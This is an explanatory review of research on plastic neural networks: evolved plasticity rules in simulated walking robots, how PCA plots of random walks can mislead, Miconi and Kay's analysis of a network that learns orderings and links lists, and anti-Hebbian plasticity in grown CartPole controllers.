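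The test is even easier to pass when updates are slow. With one update per second, the first 50 steps contain only two or three updates, so a network passes if its first weight change is twice the size of the later ones. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore come from the test rather than the networks. This makes the percentages uncertain, but the fixed point in condition E is not an artefact of the threshold, because the recordings show weight changes close to zero.

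Dittrich and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 40% for a simulated version of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. They evolved 30 networks in condition B and 30 in a version of condition E with a 20-step average and an update every tenth step. All 22 B networks that walked steadily had limit cycles. Of the 25 E networks that walked steadily, 9 reached a fixed point and 16 had limit cycles, so averaging and slow updates made fixed points possible on this harder body, but not typical.

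### The collision test

Dittrich and colleagues tested whether the fixed point in condition E is stable by hanging a 50-kilogram pendulum in the path of the HalfCheetah robot, which had met nothing like it during evolution. The robot hit the pendulum after about 19 seconds, and its reward dropped and then recovered. The weights changed more during the disturbance and then became steady again.

They also compared all the weights at each moment of the run with all the weights at every other moment. The distance between the weights before and after the collision was close to zero. This is good evidence of an attractor, because the collision moved the weights away and they came back.

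The robot's recovery after colliding with the pendulum doesn't show that the weight changes helped. Pausing the weight updates had shown that the gait hardly needs them, so a robot with frozen weights might have recovered just as well. A collision while the weights are frozen would test this, but Dittrich and colleagues report the pause and the collision only separately.

The return to the same weights also means that the network retained no information about the collision. Two further results suggest that the inherited rules largely determine where the weights settle. The weights in condition E quickly reached the same small region from five different random starts. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers evolved separate rules for running at 2, 4 and 6 metres per second. When they swapped these rules during a run, the weights moved from one fixed point to another.

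The reviewer's suspicion about the 2020 quadruped seems close to the truth for this network, because the rules rebuild much the same weights in every run. Such a network passes Ferigo and colleagues' test for "true" learning, since it still works after its weights are frozen, but those weights depend little on its experience. The test therefore can't distinguish learning from growth into a preset design.

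Condition E scored twice as high as evolved fixed weights, even though its own weights barely change. One possible explanation is that plasticity helped evolution to search. Good fixed weights evidently exist for a network of this size, since the settled weights work when frozen, but evolving weights directly did not find any as good.

### Why the 2020 robot kept walking

Dittrich and colleagues list the 2020 network as an example of condition B. If that were right, the results would conflict, because the 2020 quadruped walked well with frozen weights and the robot in condition B did not.

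But according to the appendix to Najarro and Risi's paper, only the network they evolved to drive a simulated racing car had normalised weights. The quadruped's weights were unbounded, which makes it an example of condition A. Najarro and Risi report the freezing test for the quadruped.

This removes most of the conflict. Ferigo and colleagues had already found, using the same bodies and the same task, that robots with unbounded weights kept moving after their weights were frozen and robots with normalised weights did not. The comparison is imperfect because each version evolved its own rules, but it makes normalisation a much better explanation than having four legs rather than two.

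The timing of the freeze is a less likely explanation for the failure. The 2020 quadruped needed 30 to 80 updates before it could do without more, and the robot in condition B had received 400 when its updates stopped. Stopping oscillating weights at a bad point in their cycle is also an implausible explanation, at least for soft robots, because Ferigo and colleagues' frozen robots failed with weights from every second of the run.

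One direct check would be to evolve the 2020 quadruped again with normalised weights and then freeze them. Another would be to freeze the weights in condition A, where the robot should keep running if the account given here is right. Dittrich and colleagues report pauses only for conditions B and E.

### Damage without a settled answer

The case for plasticity in walking robots rests largely on tests with damaged bodies, so it matters which kind of weight dynamics appears in those tests. Dittrich and colleagues evolved plastic networks for a four-legged robot with an intact body, a shortened right front leg or a shortened left front leg, then tested them with one rear leg shortened instead, either left or right. Networks trained with PPO did significantly better than the plastic networks on the training bodies, but the plastic networks did better on the new ones, much as in 2020.

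All the plastic networks ended in limit cycles, even with the long averages and slow updates that favour fixed points. The two conditions did not differ significantly. Dittrich and colleagues suggest that oscillating weights may make it easier to adapt when different bodies need different ways of walking.

Ferigo and colleagues also damaged their soft robots halfway through each run, giving every square a 50% chance of losing its ability to move. Plastic networks beat fixed-weight ones for both body shapes and all three sets of sensors, although in this experiment both kinds of network had evolved with this sort of damage.

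None of these experiments shows that the weights store anything about the damaged body. A normalised network could cope with the damage by reacting to its current sensor readings. Swapping the weights of an intact and a damaged robot mid-run would help to test this. If each robot then walked badly for a long time, the original weights must have held something specific to each body. If both recovered within a few updates, their walking would depend mainly on current feedback.

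### Smooth curves from random walks

Much of the talk of attractors began with PCA plots, and these can mislead. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied the method to paths with no structure at all. In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction regardless of the steps before it. With many more dimensions than steps, PCA turns such a walk into a smooth, regular curve. The reason is as follows:

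1. PCA depends only on how the positions at different times relate to one another, which their dot products measure.
2. In a space with very many dimensions, independent random steps are almost exactly perpendicular.
3. The dot product of two positions therefore depends only on how many steps they have in common, and not on which random steps the walk took.
4. All such walks consequently give the same picture. Along component k, the position follows a cosine that completes k/2 cycles over the whole recording.

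The share of the variation that component k accounts for is

6 / (π² k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third, so three components capture 83% of the variance in a path that has no preferred direction. If the first component is cos θ, the second is cos 2θ, which equals 2 cos² θ − 1, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed this with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The 2020 quadruped's recording is almost the same size, with 1,000 steps and 12,288 weights. A smooth curve in its PCA plot, or a large share of variation in the first few components, would appear even without an attractor. These patterns don't rule out learning either, since the weights of a large image-recognition network gave similar curves midway through training.

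An oscillation at 4 cycles per second completes 40 cycles in a 10-second recording. A random walk completes that many only along component 80, which accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation. So if the first two components loop 40 times, as the stride-by-stride oscillation in condition B would make them do, the oscillation is real.

A path that stays in one region is harder to interpret. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk with a constant pull towards a centre. In two or three dimensions, such a walk keeps passing near the centre, but in very many dimensions it practically never returns there and wanders at a nearly constant distance from it. If the pull removes a tenth of the displacement at each step, that distance is about 2.3 step lengths. The walk stays within bounds but never settles, because every new step is as large as the first.

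Three of Dittrich and colleagues' measurements guard against these errors. First, the total weight change per step falls close to zero in condition E, whereas it would stay high in a bounded random walk. Second, the distances between the weights at different times are calculated from every weight, so they do not depend on PCA. Third, the researchers computed one set of principal components for all the runs from the five random starts. Five random walks that ended far apart would look alike in separate PCA plots, but would end in different places when plotted on shared components.

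Networks with random or unoptimised rules, used by Najarro and Risi and by Leung and colleagues, are a weaker control. A robot with such rules does not walk, so its neurons receive no regular rhythm. The absence of a loop in its weights could be due to the rules or to the lack of a gait. To separate the two, one could record the sensor readings of a walking robot and feed them to a network with unoptimised rules. If that network's weights also followed a loop, the loop in the PCA plot would reflect the robot's stride and not anything special about the evolved rules.

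## Learning an order from pairs: recovering a network's learning algorithm step by step

A recording of a walking robot's weights shows whether they settle or oscillate, but it doesn't explain what any single change is for. In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2025) explained individual weight changes in a network that learns to put items in order. They trained the network by gradient descent rather than evolving it, but within a lifetime it learns only through its own plasticity. They simplified the task so that the weights can change at only two moments in each trial, then worked out what each change does.

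### Inferring an order and joining two lists

The network sees two items at a time and has to choose the one that ranks higher in a hidden order, which runs from A at the top to H at the bottom. In the first 20 trials of a lifetime, the two items are always neighbours in the order, such as B and C. In the last ten trials, they can be any two items. To choose B over F, the network has to work out from B > C, C > D, D > E and E > F that B ranks above F, which is called transitive inference. Humans, monkeys, rodents, birds and insects can all do this.

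Each item was a random string of 15 binary values. Every lifetime had new items, so training couldn't build any particular order into the network, and the plastic weights had to store each lifetime's order. After each lifetime, gradient descent adjusted the network's other parameters to increase its reward. Training lasted 30,000 lifetimes.

The trained network made errors like those of animals. It was more accurate the further apart two items were in the order, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. It was therefore least accurate on neighbouring pairs, although it had practised only those. It also did better on pairs that included the first or last item than on other pairs the same distance apart.

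List linking is a harder test. The network spent ten trials learning the order of A to D, ten learning the order of E to H, and four on the pair D and E. It then had one test trial with any two of the eight items. Over 2,000 runs, the network joined the lists into a single order. It could rank C above F and B above G, so the trials with D and E had changed how it ranked items that did not appear in them. As a control, Miconi and Kay replaced the four linking trials with one trial of E and F. The network then did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E, because it chose E, the top item in its list, over C, which was near the bottom of the other.

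Miconi and Kay did not explicitly train the network to link lists, but ordinary training probably gave it some practice. An eight-item order has seven neighbouring pairs, and 20 random trials often miss one of them. In about 22% of eight-item lifetimes, the missing pair leaves two unconnected lists of at least two items each. The network then has to join them during the last ten trials, which count most towards its training.

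### Four steps and one equation

The network has 200 neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for a total of 40,000 recurrent connections. Only these connections are plastic. Their effective weights have the same form as in Miconi's evolved network, W + Π ⊙ P(t). The network also produces its own modulatory signal, m.

Every connection has an eligibility trace, but gradient descent consistently set the trace to keep almost nothing from one step to the next. The plasticity rule therefore reduces to

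P(t+1) ≈ P(t) + m(t) · x(t−1) · r(t−2)ᵀ

Here r is the list of the 200 neurons' activities, and x is the list of their summed inputs, before the neurons turn them into activities. The product of x and rᵀ gives one number per connection. A weight change therefore depends only on the modulatory signal at that step, the receiving neuron's summed input one step earlier, and the sending neuron's activity two steps earlier.

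Miconi and Kay also reset the activity and the traces to zero at the start of each trial, so only the plastic weights can carry information from one trial to the next. Each trial has four steps, the fewest with which training still worked.

| Step | Event | What a weight change can combine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two items appear | No change is possible |
| 2 | The network chooses | No change is possible |
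| 3 | The network receives +1 or −1 | m at step 3, receiving neurons at step 2, sending neurons at step 1 |
| 4 | Nothing (a delay) | m at step 4, receiving neurons at step 3, sending neurons at step 2 |

Weights can change at two steps, 3 and 4. At step 3, the modulatory signal was negative whether the choice was right or wrong. At step 4, it was strongly negative after a wrong choice and positive or close to zero after a right one. This suggests that the weight change at step 4 corrects the order and the change at step 3 does something else.

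The modulatory signal alone does not show whether a negative value strengthens or weakens a connection. Miconi notes in *Meta-training plastic networks for transitive inference*, the code for the study, that reversing the sign of both the plasticity coefficients and the modulatory signal should leave the system unchanged. The plastic weights would also change sign, so their products with the coefficients would stay the same.

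### Reading the answer from one direction

The network's choice depends on its activity at step 2. The output weights for "choose item 1" are nearly opposite to those for "choose item 2", so Miconi and Kay combined them into a single direction in the space of the 200 activities, the decision axis. Activity towards one end of this axis makes the network choose item 1, and activity towards the other end leads to item 2. When they applied PCA to the step-2 activity of 2,000 runs, the first component closely matched the decision axis (correlation above 0.9). This component accounted for 27% of the variance, compared with 4% for the second.

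Miconi and Kay showed the network single items, which never happens in the task, to find out where each item lies on this axis. At step 1, an item produces a pattern of activity that depends only on the fixed input weights. One pass through the recurrent connections, including their plastic part, then turns this original pattern into a learned pattern at step 2. By trial 20, the learned patterns lay along the decision axis in the right order, with A near one end and H near the other.

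The input weights for the second item are close to the negative of those for the first (correlation about −0.9), so the network's activity at step 1 is roughly the first item's original pattern minus the second's. The recurrent connections approximately preserve this subtraction, so at step 2 the activity's position on the decision axis is the first item's position minus the second's.

Suppose, for example, that the items have these invented positions:

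| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

If B is item 1 and F is item 2, the difference is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, which is positive, so the network chooses item 1, B. If they swap places, the difference is −0.8 and the network chooses item 2, again B. This works even if the two items have never appeared together before. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 disturbs the difference, the network gets 16% of neighbouring pairs wrong, 2% of pairs two places apart and about 0.1% of pairs three places apart. This fall in errors with distance is the symbolic distance effect. Evenly spaced positions don't explain the advantage for pairs that include A or H. For that, the end items would have to lie further from their neighbours or have less noise.

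Subtraction also explains why Miconi and Kay could not reliably decode either item's rank from the activity at step 2 of trial 20. Up to that point the two items are always neighbours, so the difference between their positions shows which is higher but not where they are in the order.

Decoding works better once the network sees other pairs. In comments in the code, Miconi records that late in a lifetime a decoder could predict the first item's rank with a correlation of about 0.75. But a network whose activity held only the difference between the two items' ranks would give about the same result, because for pairs drawn at random from eight items, the correlation between the first item's rank and that difference is √(8/14), or about 0.76. The decoder's result therefore doesn't show that the activity represents the first item's rank separately.

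It is less clear whether the network needs opposite input weights for the two items. Miconi and Kay report that networks did about as well when the input weights kept their random starting values. But the published code for this variant may not keep those weights fixed. It sets a property of the input layer as a whole, which in PyTorch, the software library it uses, does not stop gradient descent from changing the layer's weights. If the reported networks came from this code, training may have changed their input weights.

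### Freezing the weights at every step

To find out how the items reach their positions, Miconi and Kay examined runs in which D and E first appeared together in trial 20. Until then, the network had in effect learned two separate lists, with D at the bottom of one and E at the top of the other. It therefore always wrongly chose E, and the weight changes that followed should have corrected the error.

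They saved the plastic weights at each of the trial's four steps. They then froze the network at each saved set of weights, showed it the eight items one at a time, and measured each item's position on the decision axis. In the robot experiments, freezing tested whether walking required further weight changes. Here it was a way to measure the network, reducing 40,000 weights to eight positions. Comparing the positions at one step with those at the next shows which items a weight change has moved.

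| Step | Items that moved, on average over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None |
| 3 | D and E, slightly |
| 4 | D and E by more, and also C and F |

At step 4, C and D moved up the order, while E and F moved down. The results were similar when the pair that first appeared in trial 20 was C and D or E and F.

The movement of C and F makes list linking possible, but it is hard to explain. The change at step 4 can combine only the activity at steps 2 and 3. D and E appear only at step 1, and C and F do not appear in the trial. The reset has also erased any activity from earlier trials. For the change to move C, the activity at step 2 must contain something specific to C, which the network can only have recovered from its plastic weights.

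### Looking for items that are not there

Miconi and Kay first correlated the network's activity at each step of trial 20 with the original pattern of each item. The patterns of D and E were strongly present at step 1, but they found no original patterns at the other steps.

They then considered that the original patterns might be the wrong ones to look for, because the connections are not equally plastic. The activity at step 2 has to change the weights so that the item's original pattern leads to a new position next time. Repeating the original pattern would do this if all the plasticity coefficients were equal, but it may not when they differ.

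In a small example, four sending neurons connect to one receiving neuron, which favours "choose item 1". The receiving neuron's input at step 3 and the modulatory signal at step 4 are both 1. When a coefficient is negative, a rise in the plastic weight lowers the effective weight.

| Sending neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item's original pattern | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plasticity coefficient | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
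| Recoded pattern | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each effective weight changes by the coefficient times the sending neuron's activity at step 2. If the original pattern returns at step 2, the four changes are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The next time the item appears, the receiving neuron's input changes by 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the item has not moved. If the recoded pattern occurs instead, the changes are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the input rises by 4. The recoded pattern therefore works perfectly even though its correlation with the original pattern is zero.

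The real network has 200 receiving neurons, each with its own coefficients, so the right recoding isn't obvious, and Miconi and Kay predicted it by optimisation. For each item, they searched for the pattern that would make Hebbian learning move the item in the correct direction, given the differences in plasticity between connections. They did the same for the decision axis, which has to be present in the receiving neurons. The correlation between an item's recoded and original patterns was always below 0.1 in magnitude.

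When they compared the recoded patterns with the recorded activity, they found the patterns for D and E at step 2, with opposite signs. C also appeared, with the same sign as D, and so did F, with the same sign as E. B and G appeared more weakly. When E was item 1 and D was item 2, all the signs reversed. The recoded decision axis appeared at step 3, and its sign matched the network's choice. The weight change at step 4 combines these two steps.

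The signs work out as follows when D is item 1, E is item 2 and the network wrongly chooses E:

| | C and D | E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Recoded patterns at step 2 | + | − |
| Decision axis at step 3 (chose item 2) | − | − |
| Modulatory signal at step 4 (wrong) | − | − |
| Product: direction of movement | + (up) | − (down) |

Miconi and Kay use the term "reinstatement" for the return of an item's pattern, and they compare it to memory reactivation in the brain. Neuroscientists often test for reactivation by looking for activity similar to what the original experience produced, but that test would not have detected reinstatement in this network.

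### How the network learns which items are neighbours

In their 2023 preprint, Miconi and Kay also looked at runs in which D and E appeared in the first trial. The recoded patterns of D and E were already present at step 2, although the plastic weights were still zero. The trained, fixed weights must therefore recode the items the network has just seen. The patterns of C and F were absent, so the network has to learn during its lifetime to reinstate neighbours.

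The small weight change at step 3 produces this learning by combining the original patterns at step 1 with the recoded patterns at step 2. As a result, after the network has seen C and D together, the original pattern of either one evokes the recoded patterns of both.

This also explains why the modulatory signal at step 3 is always negative. Suppose C is item 1 and D is item 2. D's original pattern has a minus sign at step 1, and C's recoded pattern has a plus sign at step 2, so their product is negative. With a positive modulatory signal, D would later evoke C with the wrong sign, and C would move down whenever D moved up. A negative signal makes them move together. The signal doesn't need to depend on reward, because C and D are neighbours whether or not the network chose correctly.

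In the last ten trials, however, the two items are usually not neighbours, so linking them this way would be a mistake. According to the preprint, the modulatory signal at step 3 gradually rises from its negative values over the lifetime. In at least one version of the published code, the network has an input that shows how much of its lifetime has passed. It might use this input to stop linking items once the pairs are no longer usually neighbours. Holding the input constant would test this.

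Better evidence comes from comparing runs in which the network had seen different pairs. Among the runs in which D and E first appeared together in trial 20, Miconi and Kay selected those in which C and D had not appeared together before. In these runs, C did not move. Similarly, F did not move if E and F had never appeared together. The pairs come up at random, so this comparison is almost as good as an experiment that deliberately withholds a pair. However, D can appear only with C or E in the first 20 trials, so in the runs where C did not move, D was completely new in trial 20. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of never having seen D with C from that of never having seen D at all.

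### The risk of finding what one looks for

A researcher who fails to find one pattern and then computes another may find a match in noise. The correlations in this network are also modest. Miconi and Kay plot them on a scale from −0.3 to 0.3, and at 0.3 an item's recoded pattern accounts for only 9% of the variance in activity.

The matches are still unlikely to be due to chance. Two unrelated patterns across 200 neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative. Miconi and Kay averaged over 136 runs with D first and 142 with E first, which reduces this to about 0.006. They also computed the recoded patterns from what learning would require before looking for them in the recorded activity. The matches appeared at the predicted steps with the predicted signs for all 14 ordered pairs of neighbours.

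According to the figure's caption, D and E were appearing together for the first time in these 278 runs, but the number makes this doubtful. With random selection, about 286 of 2,000 runs would show D and E on trial 20, but only about 15 would be showing them together for the first time. So most of the 278 networks had probably been shown the pair before, unlike those in the snapshot experiment.

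In another check, the preprint found that the more strongly an item's recoded pattern was present at step 2, the further the item moved at step 4. The definition of a recoded pattern almost guarantees such a relationship, so this is weaker evidence that reinstatement is critical than Miconi and Kay took it to be. In the four-neuron example, the item's movement is exactly the sum, over the neurons, of the recoded pattern times the activity at step 2, so activity that doesn't match the pattern at all can't move the item.

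The same reasoning strengthens the main conclusion. The snapshots show that C moves at step 4, and under the plasticity rule it can move only if the activity at step 2 at least partly matches its recoded pattern. This is good reason to believe in reinstatement even without the measured correlations. We still need observations to find out where the match comes from, so the first-trial recordings and the runs without C and D matter more than how strength relates to movement.

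### A solution that cannot link lists

Miconi and Kay trained 30 networks, and two of them ended with clearly lower performance. These two had learned using what Miconi and Kay call the passive solution, as opposed to the active solution with reinstatement. In a passive network, the modulatory signal at step 3 depends strongly on reward. The weight change at that step combines the items at step 1 with the choice at step 2, so reward directly strengthens or weakens the link between them. After the first several trials, this happens only when the network makes an error.

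A passive network can do transitive inference and shows the symbolic distance effect, but it fails at list linking. This is because the sending neurons' activity at step 1 contains only the items present, so the plasticity rule's weight change at step 3 can't systematically move any others. For example, after an error on D and E, those two items move but C and F don't.

Familiar patterns of behaviour therefore don't reveal which solution a network uses, unless the solutions give different results on at least one of the tests. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024), which Kay also co-wrote, reports something similar for other networks. These networks solved transitive inference in different ways, which led to different predictions about behaviour. In a large experiment, people's behaviour was inconsistent with one class of these networks.

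In Miconi and Kay's study, only networks with the active solution could link lists. That comparison alone can't show that reinstatement is responsible, because active and passive networks may differ in other ways. The argument from the plasticity rule is better evidence.

### Rebuilding the algorithm

If a description of an algorithm is complete, a program that follows it should be able to do the task. Miconi and Kay wrote such a program, a toy model without neurons, and it learned suitable positions for the items within a lifetime. This shows that the steps they describe are sufficient, but not that the network uses them, since other algorithms could produce the same order.

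The following version is simpler than theirs, with invented numbers, and can be worked through by hand:

1. Every item starts at position 0.
2. On each trial, choose the item with the higher position. Count a tie as an error.
3. After an error, move the higher-ranking item up by 0.2 and the lower-ranking one down by 0.2.
4. After the same error, take any other item that has appeared with one of these two before, and move it by 0.1 in the same direction as its partner.
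5. After a correct choice, change nothing.

Three trials are enough to learn a list of four items:

| After the trial with | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The fourth rule matters even here. Without it, B and C would both end at 0.

If a second list, E to H, goes through the same three trials, its items end at the same four positions. The next two trials show D and E, and the program gets both wrong.

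| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D and E appear together | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| After two trials, with rule 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| After two trials, without rule 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Taking one item from each list gives 16 pairs. At first, the program has 6 of them right, 6 wrong and 4 tied. With rule 4, it gets all 16 right after the two linking trials. Without rule 4 in the linking trials, C still ranks below F, and more trials with D and E won't change that.

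Linking also introduces errors. C is now tied with D, and E with F, while B has fallen below C and F below G. Miconi and Kay's network also did poorly on the pairs right next to the link, especially C and D, as did monkeys in an earlier experiment. Matching these errors is a stricter test of a reconstruction than matching the successes, because many algorithms would succeed but few would fail on the same pairs. Comparing a toy model with the network trial by trial, on identical sequences of pairs, would be an even stricter test.

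### Interventions that would test the account

In a 2025 conference abstract on the same work, Miconi describes the result as a complete mechanistic understanding. The account covers every step of a trial and explains both how the network answers and how it learns. But most of the interventions supporting it changed the network's input, using single items, two separate lists, or a history without a particular pair. The article describes no experiment that changed the activity or the modulatory signal within a trial.

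Such experiments would be easy to run, because Miconi has published the parameters of one active and one passive network. Three would be especially useful:

- **Switch off the signal at step 3.** With the modulatory signal at zero there, the network could not learn which items are neighbours. It should still be able to learn the order of a single list, perhaps less well, but not to link two lists.
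- **Remove C.** Subtract C's recoded pattern from the activity at step 2 in the trial with D and E, but only where that activity enters the eligibility trace, so that the choice stays the same. D, E and F should move as before, and C should stay where it is.
- **Replace C with G.** Put G's recoded pattern into the trace in place of C's. G should then move up with D, although the two have never appeared together.

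The plasticity rule makes the results of the second and third experiments fairly predictable, although the recoded patterns of different items may overlap. The first experiment is more informative, because we can't tell from the rule how much an active network depends on neighbours when it learns an ordinary list.

The detailed analysis also comes from one network. Miconi and Kay report that the other high-performing networks reached a similar solution.

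### What the simplifications made possible

The analysis depended on each weight change combining very little activity. Miconi and Kay chose short trials and resets to ensure this, but the very short eligibility trace resulted from training. With a longer trace, a change at step 4 would also have included activity from step 1. Reinstatement would then have been only one possible explanation for the movement of D and E, though still the only one for the movement of C and F.

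Short trials also mean that the network chooses after a single pass through its recurrent connections, so it can't work through B > C, C > D and so on when it is shown B and F. All the more elaborate processing happens after the choice and supports learning. A network with more time before its choice might have solved transitive inference differently.

The reset between trials is the most important simplification. When Miconi and Kay left it out, the trained networks consistently processed successive trials in parallel, so activity in one trial also carried information from the previous one. In such a network, C could still be active from the previous trial when D and E appear, so C's movement would no longer prove that the network had recovered it from the plastic weights.

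## Fifty thousand grown controllers: switching plasticity on and off

Miconi and Kay worked out how one network learns, but a single case can't show how often plasticity helps or which kind of rule works best. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) tried dozens of settings of the same simple plasticity rule on each of 50,000 small networks and compared the scores with plasticity on and off.

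### Growing a controller from 54 numbers

Glybovets and Medvid (2025), in *MorphoNAS*, describe the system that grows the networks. Its genome does not list any neurons or connections. In the 2026 study it consists of 54 numbers, which set how three simulated chemicals spread and suppress one another, and how cells respond to them. Growth starts from one cell on a 10 × 10 grid and repeats three steps:

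1. Every cell releases chemicals, which spread across the grid.
2. A cell that is not yet a neuron divides or becomes a neuron if the local concentrations pass certain thresholds.
3. Each neuron extends a fibre towards higher concentrations and can connect to a neuron that the fibre reaches.

A new connection's weight is the concentration at the receiving neuron divided by one plus the distance between the two neurons. For example, a concentration of 0.6 at a distance of 2 gives a weight of 0.2. All weights start between 0.01 and 1, so no connection is inhibitory at first.

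Medvid and colleagues grew the 50,000 networks from random genomes, without evolution or training. The task was CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The controller scores one point per step, up to 500. Four neurons receive the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and two output neurons determine the push.

The 2025 design resets all the other neurons to zero before each new reading. Without plasticity, the network's choice therefore depends only on the current four numbers, whereas plastic weights can carry information from earlier in the episode.

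### One rule and many settings

At every step of activity, each weight changes by

Δw = η · xᵢ · xⱼ − λ · w

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two connected neurons, and λ is the fraction of the weight that decays at each update. A positive η makes the rule Hebbian, and a negative η makes it anti-Hebbian, so joint activity weakens the connection. The rule does not include reward, and the whole network shares one value of η and one of λ.

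Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.4, both its neurons have an activity of 0.5, and λ is 0.01. The weight rises by 0.0125 − 0.004 to 0.4085 if η is 0.05, and falls to 0.3835 if η is −0.05.

Even with a small decay of λ = 0.01, half of a grown weight is gone after 69 updates, and less than 1% is left after 500. If the published equation is the whole rule, a network that balances the pole to the end finishes with weights that come almost entirely from plasticity.

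Medvid and colleagues first tried 75 combinations of η and λ on every network, with η from −0.05 to 0.05 and λ from 0 to 0.01. Some of the best rates lay at the edge of this range, so the researchers tested 2,862 of the better networks on a second grid of 248 combinations, with η from −0.5 to 0.5 and λ up to 0.1. Each score is an average over 20 episodes.

### Which networks gained

The table groups the networks by their score without plasticity. The gain is the average improvement when each network uses its own best setting. Regret is the share of that gain lost when all networks use the best common setting. Cohen's d is the average advantage of anti-Hebbian over Hebbian settings, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The gains and regret come from the first grid, and d comes from the second.

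| Group | Score without plasticity | Networks | Gain | Regret | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Below 200 | 47,638 | 2.2 | 59% | −0.14 |
| Low-mid | 200 to 349 | 1,235 | 35.7 | 52% | 0.53 |
| High-mid | 350 to 449 | 256 | 60.6 | 86% | 0.64 |
| Near-perfect | 450 to 474 | 102 | 22.5 | 89% | 0.56 |
| Perfect | 475 or more | 769 | 7.7 | 100% | −0.07 |

Plasticity could not make the weak networks, which were 95% of the total, perform well, and the perfect ones had little room to improve. In the three groups between the weak and the perfect, anti-Hebbian settings worked better than Hebbian ones. A d of 0.6 means that a randomly chosen anti-Hebbian result beats a randomly chosen Hebbian one about two times in three, if the scores are normally distributed.

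The best plasticity setting differed greatly between networks. High-mid networks gained 60.6 points on average with their own settings but only about 8 with the best shared setting. With a positive η and no decay, the worst settings lowered competent networks' scores by 85 to 120 points on average.

Picking the best of 75 noisy scores exaggerates the gain. If plasticity did nothing and the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 75 would still be about 24 points above average. To check for this, Medvid and colleagues chose each network's setting using the odd-numbered episodes and measured the gain on the even-numbered ones. Between 74% and 92% of the advantage remained, so most of it is real.

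They also evolved η and λ along with the genome. The evolved η was negative in 21 of 30 runs (p = 0.043). This is modest evidence, since one fewer negative run would have raised the p-value to 0.10. All the runs reached the maximum score within one or two generations, as did runs without plasticity, so there was little selection for helpful plasticity. Selection may just have removed positive rates that spoiled good networks.

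### Turning plasticity on when the physics changes

Medvid and colleagues then changed the physics 200 steps into the episode, either by making the pole ten times heavier or by doubling gravity. The network received no signal of the change. After it, 88 to 90% of high-mid networks did better with plasticity on throughout than without it.

That comparison can't show whether the networks adapted to the change in physics. Their weights had already been changing for 200 steps and might have reached values that work well under any physics. The cart and pole could also have been in a better position when the change came.

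The researchers therefore repeated the test with plasticity off for the first 200 steps and on afterwards. This is the reverse of freezing a walking robot's weights partway through a run. Between 66% and 69% of the benefit remained. High-mid networks with their own best settings gained an average of 53.9 points with the heavier pole and 59.9 with doubled gravity.

In this version, a network has the same weights with and without plasticity for the first 200 steps. If both runs start from the same conditions, the cart and pole are also in the same state when the physics changes, so any later difference in score must come from weight changes after that moment.

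Medvid and colleagues go too far when they call this benefit pure within-lifetime adaptation. Plasticity also helped when the physics stayed the same, by an average of 60.6 points in high-mid networks, so turning it on at step 200 might help even if nothing else changed then. A run with late plasticity and unchanged physics would test this, but they report no such control.

The closest evidence comes from networks whose plasticity stayed on throughout. In the competent groups, doubling gravity raised the benefit by 8.8 to 18.7 points compared with unchanged physics, while the heavier pole barely changed it. This suggests that the networks adapted somewhat to the new gravity, but much of the benefit may come from better control in general.

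Two further measurements add little. In one, the researchers varied when the pole became heavier. The gain from plasticity rose from 6.1 points with 100 steps left to 74.2 with 400 left. But a network earns a point for every step it survives, so it has more points to gain when more steps remain, however plasticity helps. In the other, weight changes became 13% larger after gravity doubled. But the rule multiplies two activities, so wider swings of the pole could produce larger changes without the network adapting.

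### Why anti-Hebbian rules might work better

Medvid and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that anti-Hebbian changes may decorrelate the neurons' activity, so that each neuron contributes something different. They found no relationship between the size of a network's starting weights and its preference for anti-Hebbian rules (p = 0.56). This is a poor test of decorrelation, because the size of the weights does not show how correlated the activity is.

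In *Unveiling the role of plasticity rules in reservoir computing*, Morales, Mirasso and Soriano (2021) measured the correlations directly in recurrent networks of 300 neurons that predicted a chaotic signal. They ran an anti-Hebbian rule on the recurrent connections, then stopped it and trained the output. After eight passes through the data, the average prediction error had fallen from 0.05 to 0.004, and the neurons had become less correlated. With more than ten passes, the correlations dropped sharply but the error rose again, and eventually the network began to oscillate by itself. Medvid and colleagues report no such measurements for the grown controllers, so this explanation remains open.

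They favour the other explanation, that anti-Hebbian rules prevent runaway growth. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, describe the problem as a feedback loop. Joint activity strengthens a connection, which makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the connection further. Under an anti-Hebbian rule, joint activity weakens the connection instead, which makes the receiving neuron less active.

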